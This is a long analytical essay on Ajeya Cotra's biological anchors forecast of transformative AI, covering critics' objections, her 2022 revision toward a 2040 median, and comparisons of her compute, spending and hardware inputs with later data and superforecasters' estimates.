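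Training compute is proportional to the number of data points, so entering the new ratio multiplies the compute required under all three neural-network anchors by about 60. The medium-horizon median then becomes affordable in about 2057 instead of 2045. With a corresponding change to the genome anchor, the median of the whole forecast moves about ten years later.

The notebook derives the number of parameters from the brain, so a discovery about data can't make the model smaller. It can only increase the amount of data the same model needs. Critics argued that DeepMind had found a way to reach a given level of performance with less computation, which should bring transformative AI closer. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion, for about the same training computation.

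The two sides differ in whether they hold the model's size or its performance fixed. If a transformative model must be a certain size, the study implies that training it takes more compute. If it must reach a certain level of performance, the study implies that training takes less compute, because a smaller model with more training can perform as well.

At 20 data points per parameter, training computation grows with the square of model size, because a larger model takes more computation to run and needs more data. By the formula, a model about eight times smaller than Cotra's would cancel a 60-fold increase in training computation. Her median model uses ten times as much computation as the brain, and the smaller one would use about 1.3 times as much. So if better training removes most of the tenfold penalty that Cotra added for human designs, the forecast doesn't change. If it removes more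 than that, the forecast moves earlier.

There is some reason to expect such a reduction. Cotra chose the penalty partly by comparing existing models with animals, and found it reasonable to call GPT-3 more sophisticated than a bee. But by Chinchilla's standard, GPT-3 was trained on far too little data for its size. A well-trained model of the same size would have compared better with animals and justified a smaller penalty. This is a good reason to change the model size along with the data, though it doesn't establish that the penalty should fall by a factor of eight.

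Users also have to avoid counting the Chinchilla result twice. The training requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, and the spreadsheet already includes a trend for later algorithms that need less compute. Chinchilla's saving is one of those later improvements. But the study also showed that Cotra's power law probably underestimated the data that very large models need, which is an error in the 2020 requirement itself. A user would need to correct the power law, reconsider the model's size and then check that the algorithmic trend doesn't include the same saving again.

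For language models, the new ratio hardly changes the short-horizon anchor. A common rule is that training such a model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token. For 3 × 10^14 parameters and 6 × 10^15 tokens, that is about 10^31 FLOP, the short-horizon median in Part 3. A shorter horizon than the anchor's median of 32 seconds and less compute per token offset the extra data. Someone who thinks a brain-sized GPT would be transformative can therefore accept the Chinchilla result and still use Cotra's original short-horizon figure.

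### Roodman's objection to adding the anchors

Roodman wrote his review in April 2020, about five months before Cotra released the draft, but the review only became public in September 2022. He objected to the notebook's adding of the anchors' weighted curves, a practice he called "ecumenism". In his view, the anchors are uncertain measurements of one quantity, and adding their curves throws away the information that the anchors must agree. The standard Bayesian method for combining such measurements is to multiply the curves at each point and rescale the result.

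The two methods give very different curves. Suppose two anchors have medians of 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude. Adding them with equal weight produces a broad curve that covers both medians. Multiplying them produces a single narrower peak at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is rather unlikely under either anchor. Roodman acknowledged that this looks odd, and explained that the combined curve centres on the least unlikely estimate, given both measurements.

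If a user multiplies the distributions of all six anchors in the simplified model, the requirement has a median of about 2 × 10^34 FLOP and a standard deviation of only one order of magnitude. The median date moves only a few years earlier, to the mid-2040s, because the new requirement is close to the medium-horizon anchor's. But the probability by 2036 falls from about 20% to under 1%, and by the early 2050s it rises to about 90%. A user would have to rewrite the step in Cotra's files that combines the anchors to get this result, because no weighted sum can be so much narrower than all the anchors in it.

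Readers of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mostly defended addition. One pointed out that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first achievable transformative model will be like. A short-horizon model and a long-horizon model can't both be first, so looking for an amount of computation that fits both descriptions makes no sense. Multiplication would be right if the anchors were separate sources of information about a single requirement. Another commenter suggested that Cotra's method was a form of Bayesian model averaging, in which a forecaster assigns a probability to each model of the world and averages their predictions.

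A third commenter noted that Cotra didn't intend every anchor as a complete estimate. For evolution, she could have divided the total by her guess of how much more efficient human-directed training would be, but she left it mostly unadjusted and treated it as a soft upper bound. Multiplying it with the other anchors would treat that bound as a measurement and raise the combined estimate for no good reason.

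These replies convincingly defend addition, because Cotra defines a weight in a way that allows only one anchor to be right. But Roodman was less interested in mechanical multiplication than in finding the least implausible way to reconcile such large disagreements, and in whether the answer might favour a single framework.

The framework he came to prefer has two levels of training. The inner level adjusts the parameters of one network, much as an animal learns while it matures. The outer level does the equivalent of evolution by adjusting the hyperparameters, the design choices researchers make before a run begins. A complete inner run, with its huge number of small updates, counts as a single step at the outer level. Total computation is the amount used in one run multiplied by the number of runs needed to find a good design.

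This is close to the analogy of the commenter who guessed that researchers would need 10 to 100 lifetimes of computation. A human lifetime takes about 10^24 FLOP, so the evolution anchor's 10^41 equals 10^17 lifetimes. Roodman's framework can therefore represent both ends of Cotra's range in one formula. But a user still has to choose a number of runs between ten and 10^17, and that choice is about as uncertain as the choice between anchors.

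### Lin's case for a larger remainder

Jennifer Lin disputed the 10% probability that Cotra gives to "none of these". She wrote *A review of the bio anchors report* in April 2022 and posted it that October, after it won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Lin argued that the model architectures of 2022 might not scale to human-level general intelligence. She also doubted that researchers could find a better architecture by imitating evolution, since nobody knows how to define a set of designs that contains a suitable one and is small enough to search efficiently.

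The second argument weakens the evolution anchor as a bound on the computation needed. A commenter summarised Lin's worry as a dilemma about how many designs to search. If researchers define the set too narrowly, they exclude the design that works, and if they define it too broadly, they may not find that design even with 10^44 FLOP, a thousand times the evolution anchor's median. Either way, more computation might not solve the problem.

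The commenter read Lin as giving this possibility about 50% and Cotra as giving it 10%, and thought even 5% was generous given the history of AI progress and what people know about the brain. The disagreement seemed to come down to different intuitions, and Lin accepted this description.

The remainder limits the whole curve, so the effect of changing it is easy to calculate. If a user raises it from 10% to 50% and shrinks the anchor weights in proportion, the probability for 2036 falls from 18% to about 10%, and the probability for 2050 falls from 46% to about 25%. If the remainder stays at 50%, the probability never reaches 50%, so the forecast has no median. If the remainder shrinks as quickly as it does in the tournament organisers' copy of the template, to 15% by 2100, the probability for 2100 is about 68% and the median falls in the second half of the century. Lowering the remainder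 to 5%, as the commenter would, brings the median forward by only about a year.

Lin thought that this one number could dominate discussions of timelines as long as people chose it freely. Someone who expects the brain to have a lot of "special sauce" has little reason to care about the rest of the calculation. She wanted more work on estimating the number and thought there were probably better arguments than hers. Her criticism is correct about the model's structure. Cotra had explicitly ruled out the value Lin preferred.

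Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that most contemporary challenges to the report's assumptions had been wrong. TAI has not arrived, so this doesn't prove that existing architectures will be enough. But Lin's 50% depended partly on doubts about whether the architectures of 2022 would keep scaling, and their progress since then is a reason to lower it.

### Slower chips and a misread sensitivity test

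Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (February 2022) deals with the spreadsheet rather than the notebook. He objected to its single values for the three trends and to the fast fall it assumes in the price of computation. From these two points he concluded that the forecast should be wider and later, but he didn't calculate a new median.

As evidence that hardware progress had slowed, he cited the Median Group, a research organisation, which had found that computation per dollar doubled about every 3.5 years over the previous decade. Growth in the performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had also slowed. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so that chips could run faster without overheating. He expected newer data to look worse because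 of the GPU shortage.

| Change to the simplified model | Median | Probability by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar doubles every 3.5 years | 6 to 7 years later | Slightly lower |
| The same, with all algorithmic halving times 40% longer | About 8 years later | Lower |
| Independent errors in the three trends, with no change to their central values | Almost unchanged | 9% to 10%, up from 8% |

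Barnett's conclusion is therefore "later" almost entirely because of slower chips, and "wider" because of uncertainty about the trends. A user who accepts only his point about uncertainty gets a slightly higher probability of an early date. One commenter who agreed with him on that point hoped someone would add the uncertainty to the spreadsheet.

The second row of the table reflects a question that Barnett discussed with Holden Karnofsky. They agreed that nobody should change the hardware trend alone. But Barnett didn't expect algorithms to improve faster to make up for slower chips. Researchers would have more reason to look for better algorithms, but less hardware to test them on. In Cotra's model, this adds only about a year or two to the delay, because the savings from algorithms reach their ceilings anyway.

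Other commenters questioned whether the data measured the right price. One suggested that specialised chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic could make the price of large training runs fall faster than that of computation in general, at least for the next few years and maybe for ten. Another pointed out that many published trends use a chip's theoretical peak speed, but training runs reach only part of it. The research group EleutherAI, for example, had found that the connections between chips were the bottleneck when it trained its 20-billion-parameter language model. Better connections would therefore make training cheaper even if the price per unit of peak speed stayed the same. Cotra already assumes that a run gets about a third of the peak speed, but the figures include no separate trend for that fraction.

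Karnofsky had written that every way of running the analysis pointed to TAI this century. Barnett also objected that this was true "by the slimmest of margins", because the conservative settings gave a median right at 2100. The other published readings put that median 10 or 20 years earlier, so the margin seems wider than he thought, though it still depends on Cotra's hardware forecast.

Another hardware criticism was wrong because its writer misread someone else's test. The blogger nostalgebraist, who is also on Aldred's list, lowered the ceiling on FLOP per dollar and looked at the probability for 2100. It was still 34% with no improvement in computers, and 52% with a 144-fold improvement from conventional methods and a further sixfold gain from specialised chips. Cotra's ceiling, about 10,000 times higher than that, gives 78%.

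Dan Luu, who writes about technology, then repeated these figures in an essay on futurists' predictions. He thought the 34% already included the 144-fold improvement, so a sixfold gain appeared to add 18 percentage points while the next 10,000-fold gain added only 26. He concluded that the model produced nonsense. A commenter traced the figures back and explained that the 18 points came from the whole 864-fold improvement, about three orders of magnitude, and that the next four orders of magnitude added 26 points. Both steps add about six points per order of magnitude, as expected from a model that spreads the requirement over some 20 orders of magnitude. Luu corrected his essay.

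The probability is still 34% without any improvement in computers because the spreadsheet also assumes that spending on one run grows from $1 billion to about $2.2 trillion by 2100, and that better algorithms reduce the training requirement by as much as five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Together, these trends make much of the short-horizon anchor affordable with existing chips. A reader who finds the result absurd probably disagrees with the assumed growth in spending, since the test removed the growth in hardware performance.

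The same commenter, who disclosed being married to Cotra, also rejected Luu's claim that the end of Moore's law was the most important variable, and thought the wide range of horizon lengths influenced the forecast more. Changing the ceiling by seven orders of magnitude greatly changed the probability for 2100 but had much less effect on the next 10 or 20 years. Physics limits the ceiling from above and ordinary progress limits it from below, so a non-expert's estimate is not simply arbitrary.

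### Simulating the environment for evolution

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP for the evolution anchor covers the computation in animals' nervous systems. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued that anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate the world those animals lived in, since neurons respond to what happens around them. In the same way, a program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a network. Sempere's objection led to a dispute about which questions the spreadsheet could be used to answer.

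He didn't know how much computation simulating the omitted environment would take. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^27 FLOP over evolutionary history, which is far too little to matter. A detailed simulation of the whole planet could take vastly more computation than the neurons. Britain was already paying £1.2 billion for a supercomputer to model the weather and climate alone.

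Cotra had discussed the problem briefly in the report. She thought it likely, though not certain, that running the model would take more computation than running its environment. As she understood it, programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves, and larger models could still get better at the same games.

A commenter argued that a rich environment could be simulated without adding much to Cotra's total. Cotra assumes that all the animals alive at one time performed 10^25 FLOP per second, and the commenter allowed another 4 × 10^24 for the environment. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so this gives roughly 10^10 FLOP per second for each square metre, or about 10^12 for each ten-metre square, which is close to the speed of a powerful graphics card. The commenter thought this would probably be enough for a very detailed simulation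 of physics.

The result depends on which creatures need a detailed world. If each of the 10^21 worm-like creatures needs its own graphics card, the total rises by about seven orders of magnitude. Sempere also pointed out that objects move between squares and that a simulation has to stay consistent when it gives some areas more computation than others. Interactions between many creatures would make the work harder to divide among computers, so the simulation might take decades even if someone could pay for it.

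Another participant accepted the calculation for 2020 but questioned the later years. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress is based on evidence from machine learning, such as image recognition, and there is little reason to expect the computation needed for physics simulations to fall at the same rate.

The first commenter replied that the sheet, with its separate rate for each anchor, "already handles this nuance". The other participant answered with an imaginary model that predicts AI in the year 2022 + N. If its author set N to 1,000 and published a forecast of 3022, a critic might argue that N should be 10. Telling the critic that users can change N would not answer the criticism, because it doesn't show that 1,000 was right.

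That is a fair reply. The separate rates let Cotra's framework represent slower progress for evolution, but she could still have chosen the wrong rate. The sheet also can't represent the objection exactly, because it applies one rate to the whole anchor. The compute needed for the neurons and the compute needed for the environment would fall at different rates, and whichever fell more slowly would eventually make up most of the total.

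If simulating the environment takes 4 × 10^40 FLOP and better algorithms never reduce that figure, the total in 2100 is still about 4 × 10^40, even though algorithms have cut the neurons' share to 10^36. A user can approximate this by letting algorithms reduce the anchor's compute by only about half an order of magnitude instead of five. In the simplified model, that change lowers the probability for 2100 by about five percentage points and hardly affects the probability for 2050. Both sides in the exchange expected little effect on their own timelines.

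*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a later review by Ahuja and Schmidt, tried to quantify how far various criticisms would change Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. Adding an environment that takes little compute to simulate leaves the estimate the same. Simulating the whole Earth raises it to about 10^45 by one method, or to 10^60 if every molecule is simulated. A separate argument, that life on Earth may have evolved intelligence unusually quickly, could add up to six orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt also used thermodynamics to make their own estimate, with an accompanying Google Sheet, and got 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's.

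Sempere cared about the evolution anchor, despite its 10% weight, because he found it a particularly forceful argument for sceptics. They might reject every comparison between brains and neural networks but still accept that repeating evolution would probably produce intelligence. If the compute needed to repeat it is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, they have less reason to expect TAI this century. A change that hardly moves Cotra's median could delay the forecast by decades or more for someone who relied on this anchor alone.

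## The author's 2022 revision and the inputs it changed

In August 2022, almost two years after she released the files, Cotra published new probabilities for TAI. Her median had moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She said the revision catalogued fairly gradual changes in her thinking and that no especially sharp change had prompted it.

| TAI by | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% (spreadsheet output) | 15% |
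| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

In the revision, Cotra summarized her 2020 result as a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036. This is slightly below the spreadsheet's 18%, which is consistent with her view that the sheet's early probabilities were too high. She used 2036 because Karnofsky's 2016 claim was about that year.

To show how far her view of 2036 had moved, she compared odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, new odds equal old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the event. For 2036 the ratio is

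(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

Cotra took this to mean that what she had observed and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The same calculation for 2050 gives a ratio of 1.5. Her probability that TAI arrives before 2036 rose by 20 percentage points, with 10 points moved from the period between 2036 and 2050 and 10 from the years after 2050.

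### Where the new probabilities came from

Cotra's new probabilities came from her judgment. She called them her personal timelines, expected them to be volatile, and published no new anchor weights or spreadsheet output with them. She calculated the ratio of 3.05 from the two probabilities, so it measures the size of the change but isn't separate evidence for it.

In 2020, her view was close to the model's output because other ways of thinking about timelines didn't give her much reason to depart from it. A reader could therefore open the spreadsheet and see why her median was about 2050. Readers can't check the 2040 median this way because she didn't say which settings would produce it, although most of her reasons for the revision correspond to an input.

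| Reason | Input it affects | How a user could enter it |
|---|---|---|
| A lower bar for TAI | Model size and horizon length | In the notebook, but Cotra gave no new size |
| Less need for costly learning-to-learn | Weights of the horizon anchors | Move weight to shorter horizons |
| Scaled-up language models | A separate GPT-N anchor | In the GPT-N files |
| Spending and research that respond to AI's success | All three trends | Only as faster fixed trends |
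| Deep learning kept scaling | Probability that scaled-up 2020 methods are enough | Raise the anchor weights |
| Benchmarks rose faster than forecasters expected | None | – |
| Computation was cheaper in 2020 than she had thought | FLOP per dollar | Replace one number |
| Larger models need more data | The exponent α | Raise it from 0.8 to 1 |
| Few successful products based on language models | None directly | – |

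### A lower bar and shorter horizons

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was the lower bar. When she wrote the report, she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of developing AI would be enough. The definition of TAI she had given Filan in 2021, a tenfold increase in economic growth, is compatible with either picture, but she had changed her view of the system that would set off that growth.

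Cotra illustrated this with a simplified example in which people need ten more years to develop an AI scientist. If they suddenly had AI developers that made the field progress ten times faster, they would need only one year. An AI that can automate one field should also be easier to build than one that can automate every field, so she expected it to be appreciably smaller. In the notebook, a model a third as large needs about a seventh as much training computation.

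A commenter doubted that a shortage of human labour was holding AI research back. A lack of computing power can limit even small experiments, and the commenter attributed much of the recent progress on two well-known benchmarks to simple methods combined with enormous training runs. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, removing all the human work only doubles the pace, and the ten years become five instead of one. This is a serious objection to the tenfold figure, but it does not affect the argument about model size.

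Another commenter questioned whether automating AI research would lead to automating science. The commenter suggested that trying many small changes to a network's design might steadily improve AI without producing the new way of learning that other sciences might require. Cotra didn't expect one sudden discovery to make AI general. She told a third commenter that coding models already helped a little with research and that later ones would automate more and more complex parts of it, perhaps quite quickly.

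The lower bar also weakened her main reason for expecting long horizons, which was that a model might need long-horizon training to learn new skills efficiently. Developers might have to train it on many skills that each take a person hours or months to learn, and each attempt to learn one would be a single, very long data point. This possibility had helped raise her median horizon to several subjective hours.

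In 2022 Cotra still thought this kind of training would take a lot of compute. As counterevidence, people cited language models that continue a pattern after two examples, but a bilingual person would see the pattern at once, so the task has a short horizon. They also cited EfficientZero, a program that learned how Atari games worked from about two hours of play. Cotra replied that a person needs perhaps 15 to 60 seconds to see what is going on in such a game. A commenter thought the comparison was unfair because that person has already spent years watching objects move and collide. Cotra thought better evidence would be a model that trained on many games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours.

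Her estimate of what efficient learning would require therefore hardly changed, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. A model that develops AI can learn from public code, companies' private code and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Code shows much of the reasoning behind a program, whereas a biology paper omits much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. In the files, this argument affects how weight is divided between the anchors, but not the horizon ranges.

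Cotra also gave significant weight to a GPT-N anchor like the one in the intern's files, with a horizon of about one subjective second rather than the 32 seconds of the short-horizon anchor. The new anchor concerns the amount of computation, so developers could still fine-tune the model with feedback on its actions, provided this took far less data than the original training.

One commenter asked whether enough text existed to train the report's median model. Nostalgebraist had estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens were publicly available. By the commenter's reading, the model needed 22 trillion data points, about seven times as many. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, it would need almost 2,000 times the available text. The spreadsheet has no limit on data, so it counts the GPT-N anchor in full as soon as someone can afford the computation. Another commenter expected researchers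 to find easy ways to use data more efficiently, now that a shortage gave them a reason to look.

### Trends that respond to AI's success

Cotra now wanted to replace the spreadsheet's fixed trends with a model of how much progress each increase in research investment produces. For example, if algorithms have been doubling in efficiency every two years while research effort doubled every four, each doubling of effort produces two doublings of efficiency. If profitable AI products then attracted enough money for effort to double every two years, algorithms would double in efficiency every year.

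The spreadsheet can't model this because its growth rates don't depend on how capable or profitable AI has become. A user can enter a faster halving time but has to decide in advance how much faster, which the better model would calculate. AI systems that do part of the research would be a second source of acceleration, possibly a larger one than any realistic increase in the number of human researchers.

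Cotra credited Tom Davidson with the research that developed this idea. An Astral Codex Ten post, quoted on the page *Ajeya Cotra* in a wiki about the blog, attributes part of her move to 2040 to Davidson's compute-centric framework, which she had read and found convincing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the version Davidson published in 2023 moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by including AI's contribution to its own development. This ten-year shift is about as large as Cotra's whole revision, although she had several other reasons for an earlier date.

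Cotra did not change the starting rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter asked whether she still assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, since newer data reportedly suggested one year. Astral Codex Ten later identified this input as the one furthest from what happened. Her new approach would have assumed faster progress in later years, but still from a starting rate that was too slow.

### Evidence from two years of progress

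Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale. In her model, Cotra had already assumed an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would be enough without requiring as much computation as the evolution anchor. In a footnote, she refers readers to row 17 of the sheet "Main" for this figure.

Two years without a major failure made her modestly more confident. If she had raised the 80% to 85% and kept the anchors in proportion, the probability for 2036 would have risen by only about one percentage point. She had built her model expecting scaling to continue, so seeing it continue could not change the forecast much.

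Faster benchmark progress is harder to connect to the files. The anchors compare models with brains, and Cotra had never been sure what this implied about specific skills in the near term. For example, she asked how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for coding over millennia. She had not tracked particular capabilities closely and would have deferred to professional forecasters. When progress on several benchmarks exceeded their predictions, she counted it as evidence for shorter timelines, but she didn't know how much weight to give it.

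### The hardware correction

The correction to FLOP per dollar is the only one of her reasons that comes with a complete calculation. Cotra decided that her figure for 2020, 10^17 FLOP per dollar, was too low by a factor of

2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 9.4

The first factor of 2.5 reflects the move from Nvidia's V100, the chip behind her estimate, to the A100, which did two to three times as much computation per dollar. The second 2.5 reflects the price, since large companies paid between a third and half of the public rental rate she had used. The factor of 1.5 reflects utilisation, because training runs had gone from using about a third of a chip's peak speed to about half.

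Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017 and the A100 in 2020. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it should grow by a factor of 2.3 in three years, which is close to the first correction. Cotra had mistakenly dated an older chip's performance to 2020, so the correction doesn't imply that hardware was improving faster than she had assumed.

She kept the 2.5-year doubling time, which she understood had roughly held, though she hadn't investigated it deeply. *Trends in GPU price-performance* found the same rate in data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs typically used in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for the top GPUs. These results support her rate rather than the 3.5-year doubling time that Barnett had cited. But nearly all the data come from before her forecast began, so they test her estimate of the past trend more than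 her prediction.

A user applies the correction by replacing the template's 2025 value of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar with 3.8 × 10^18. This 9.4-fold gain is 3.2 doublings, or about eight years of hardware progress at 0.4 doublings a year. It brings the forecast forward by only about two and a half years, because hardware is just one of the trends that make a training run affordable. Spending doubles 0.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 0.4 times, so with hardware included, effective computation doubles 1.3 times a year.

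The effect is larger near the median, where spending and algorithmic progress are approaching their ceilings and the other trends take longer to provide the same gain. In the simplified model that produced the earlier estimates, the correction brings the median forward by four to five years, almost half of the ten years by which Cotra changed her own median.

### Reasons for a later date

Cotra counted the Chinchilla result as a reason to expect TAI later. She was also surprised that companies hadn't done more to sell language models. In a reply, she said she had in mind assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that people found more exciting than OpenAI's Codex. One commenter suspected that large companies were holding products back for fear of a public-relations disaster. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, and the lack of products soon became weak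 evidence for long timelines.

Cotra also still rejected some claims often made alongside short timelines, such as that a transformative model would be cheap. She gave only about a 15% chance that training one would cost less than $10 billion. On the spreadsheet's trend, spending on a single run doesn't reach that level until late 2031, and her new probabilities imply roughly a 20% chance of TAI by then. The 15% and 20% figures are consistent only if spending grows somewhat faster than in the spreadsheet. She expected spending to respond to AI's success, so the difference isn't a serious inconsistency.

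### Entering the changes

Cotra didn't rerun the files, but the simplified model can approximate the results. The table below starts with her 2020 settings and adds the hardware correction. The next column also moves ten percentage points of weight from the long-horizon anchor to a GPT-N anchor, which has a one-second horizon and the short-horizon anchor's rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra gave no figure for this change, so the ten points are only illustrative.

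| TAI by | 2020 settings | With the hardware correction | With GPT-N as well | Cotra in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 8% | 13% | 18% | 15% |
| 2036 | 20% | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| 2040 | 31% | 41% | 49% | 50% |
| 2050 | 53% | 62% | 68% | 60% |

Two modest changes nearly reproduce her new probabilities up to 2040. The match is partly luck, because the simplified model's dates are a few years early, but it shows that a median near 2040 was compatible with her framework. It is also unclear why she didn't go further, since the two changes leave out the smaller model, the responsive trends and the surprising benchmark results.

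The Chinchilla result could account for much of the difference. The 60-fold rise in the training requirement more than cancels the hardware correction if the model's size stays fixed. A model two and a half times smaller would make up the rest under the new scaling law. Cotra thought the reasons for shorter timelines were much stronger overall, so a user who enters all her arguments must give the lower bar a substantial effect, though her post doesn't establish how large.

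### The uneven yearly probabilities

Several readers checked whether the new probabilities were consistent with one another. Cotra had said that her probability of TAI now rose from 10% to 60% over 24 years (about 2026 to 2050), down from 32 years (about 2032 to 2064). This implied a 10% chance of TAI by 2026, which one commenter repeated emphatically.

| Period | Percentage points added | Points per year | Chance per year if TAI has not yet arrived |
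|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.4% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 | 3.3 | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 | 3.75 | 6.3% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 | 1 | 2.2% |

The yearly probability halves after 2026 and then almost triples after 2030. A reader who plotted the figures found the dip unjustified and suggested lowering the 2026 probability from 10% to 5%. Another preferred to keep the 10% but move it to 2027 or 2028, because the 2026 figure seemed less carefully considered than those for 2030 and 2036. Someone objected that smoothing the curve could discard a real intuition about 2026. Another commenter suggested that the dip could occur because growth in training computation might reach its limit before then.

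That last explanation is possible, but it doesn't fit Cotra's model, where spending keeps rising quickly throughout the 2020s. The settings that give 10% by 2026 in the simplified model add eight more points by 2030, not five. More likely, she rounded the start of the 24-year span too early. The 2026 figure came from a remark about how concentrated her forecast had become, while she stated the later probabilities directly.

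The sharp fall after 2040 drew a similar objection. One commenter pointed out that, on her figures, someone who reached 2040 without TAI would give it only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years. He would have expected a much higher chance, even though his median was slightly earlier than hers.

Cotra conceded that her numbers would probably change with more reflection, but she wasn't sure the pattern was wrong. Spending on large models was rising quickly from a low level, so each year added a lot of computation. If TAI still hadn't arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to increase that further. The commenter agreed that growth would slow, but argued that nobody could be confident it would slow around 2040. Averaging over several possible dates would produce a gentler decline.

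The model's results support the commenter's point. With the hardware correction and the GPT-N anchor, the probability rises by about 3.1 percentage points a year before 2040 and 1.9 a year afterwards, a drop of about 40% in the yearly increase. In Cotra's own probabilities, the yearly increase drops by more than 70%.

She gives a better defence in a footnote. If most of the reasoning that led her to expect TAI fairly soon was wrong, she would fall back on simple priors, and her probability would climb very slowly towards 75%. Reaching 2040 without TAI would be evidence that the reasoning was wrong, so her yearly probability could fall even if computation kept growing at the same speed. The spreadsheet doesn't include this kind of update, because its anchor weights stay the same when a year passes without TAI.

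### Pressures on the numbers

Cotra also called putting numbers on timelines "a kind of insane and stressful exercise" and described influences on her estimates that had little to do with evidence. A large change would make her earlier report look less reasonable, which gave her an incentive to update slowly and hope the original forecast was still right. She considered this the most important bias that might be keeping her median too late.

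Other pressures pushed her towards earlier dates. Most of her friends and colleagues took short timelines for granted, and she thought this helped many of them justify devoting their careers to AI risk. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long. They almost never told her that her timelines were too short, although she expected most economists and machine-learning researchers to think so. She was less curious about their objections than she thought she should be. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds where AI advanced quickly and hardly any imagining worlds where it advanced slowly.

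Cotra made no numerical correction for these biases. One commenter observed that people with very different arguments tended to give similar medians, and thought timelines research was mainly useful for revealing disagreements about other things. Cotra agreed that this was more of the research's value within the community, but she also wanted people outside the community to know that TAI really could come soon.

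The new median had little effect on Open Philanthropy's grants. In theory, it justified moving money to AI risk from areas such as biosecurity. But Cotra wrote that the organisation had already wanted to spend more on AI risk under its earlier view, and was limited by the capacity to find and evaluate suitable grants. She expected the largest change in her own behaviour to be conveying more urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy.

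## The recorded inputs compared with other forecasts and later data

It is too early to tell whether the median forecast of 2052 is right, but most of the numbers behind it are easier to judge because they concern earlier years. For 2025, Cotra's spreadsheet gives $1 billion for the most expensive training run and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Readers can compare both figures with estimates of what companies paid and how much computation they got.

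Checking each input separately also reveals errors that cancel out. If companies spent a tenth of what Cotra expected but got ten times as much computation per dollar, the largest training run would be the size she predicted, although both inputs were wrong. The forecast could still go wrong later, since spending and hardware have different growth rates and limits.

The training compute requirement is much harder to check. Until someone trains a transformative model, large training runs that fail to produce one can only provide evidence against the lower estimates.

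### Matching the tournament's questions to the inputs

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts that overlap with three of Cotra's trends. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question. Hadshar converted their median answers into Cotra's units and entered them in a copy of her template.

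| Question | Input it was matched to | Superforecasters | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price of one GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050 | FLOP per dollar at the start | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 (3.8 × 10^18 after her 2022 correction) |
| The same | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050 | Spending on one run at the start | $35 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 |
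| The same | Doubling time of spending | 8.4 years | 2 years in the template, 2.5 in Hadshar's list |
| Improvement in training efficiency on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, by the end of 2024 and 2030 | Halving time of the training requirement | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years |

The hardware question was about the price of computing speed, whereas Cotra's input is the amount of computation per dollar, so converting between them depends on how long a chip runs. Hadshar describes this as a conversion from petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to about $120 per petaFLOPS-day.

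Hadshar calculated each growth rate as the constant rate that connects the forecasts for two years. A doubling time of 8.4 years gives about three doublings between 2024 and 2050, which raises spending from $35 million to only about $300 million. This method leaves out the forecasts for the years in between. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was about $100 million, but the constant rate gives less than $60 million.

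Kokotajlo ran into this problem when he commented on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a personal assessment of the same forecasts. He extended the most aggressive inputs in her table to 2032, got $140 million and wondered whether the forecasters were living in an alternate reality. He later apologised for the numbers, because the forecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million. He still thought that was too low, since Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing power.

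### The model's output with the superforecasters' inputs

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
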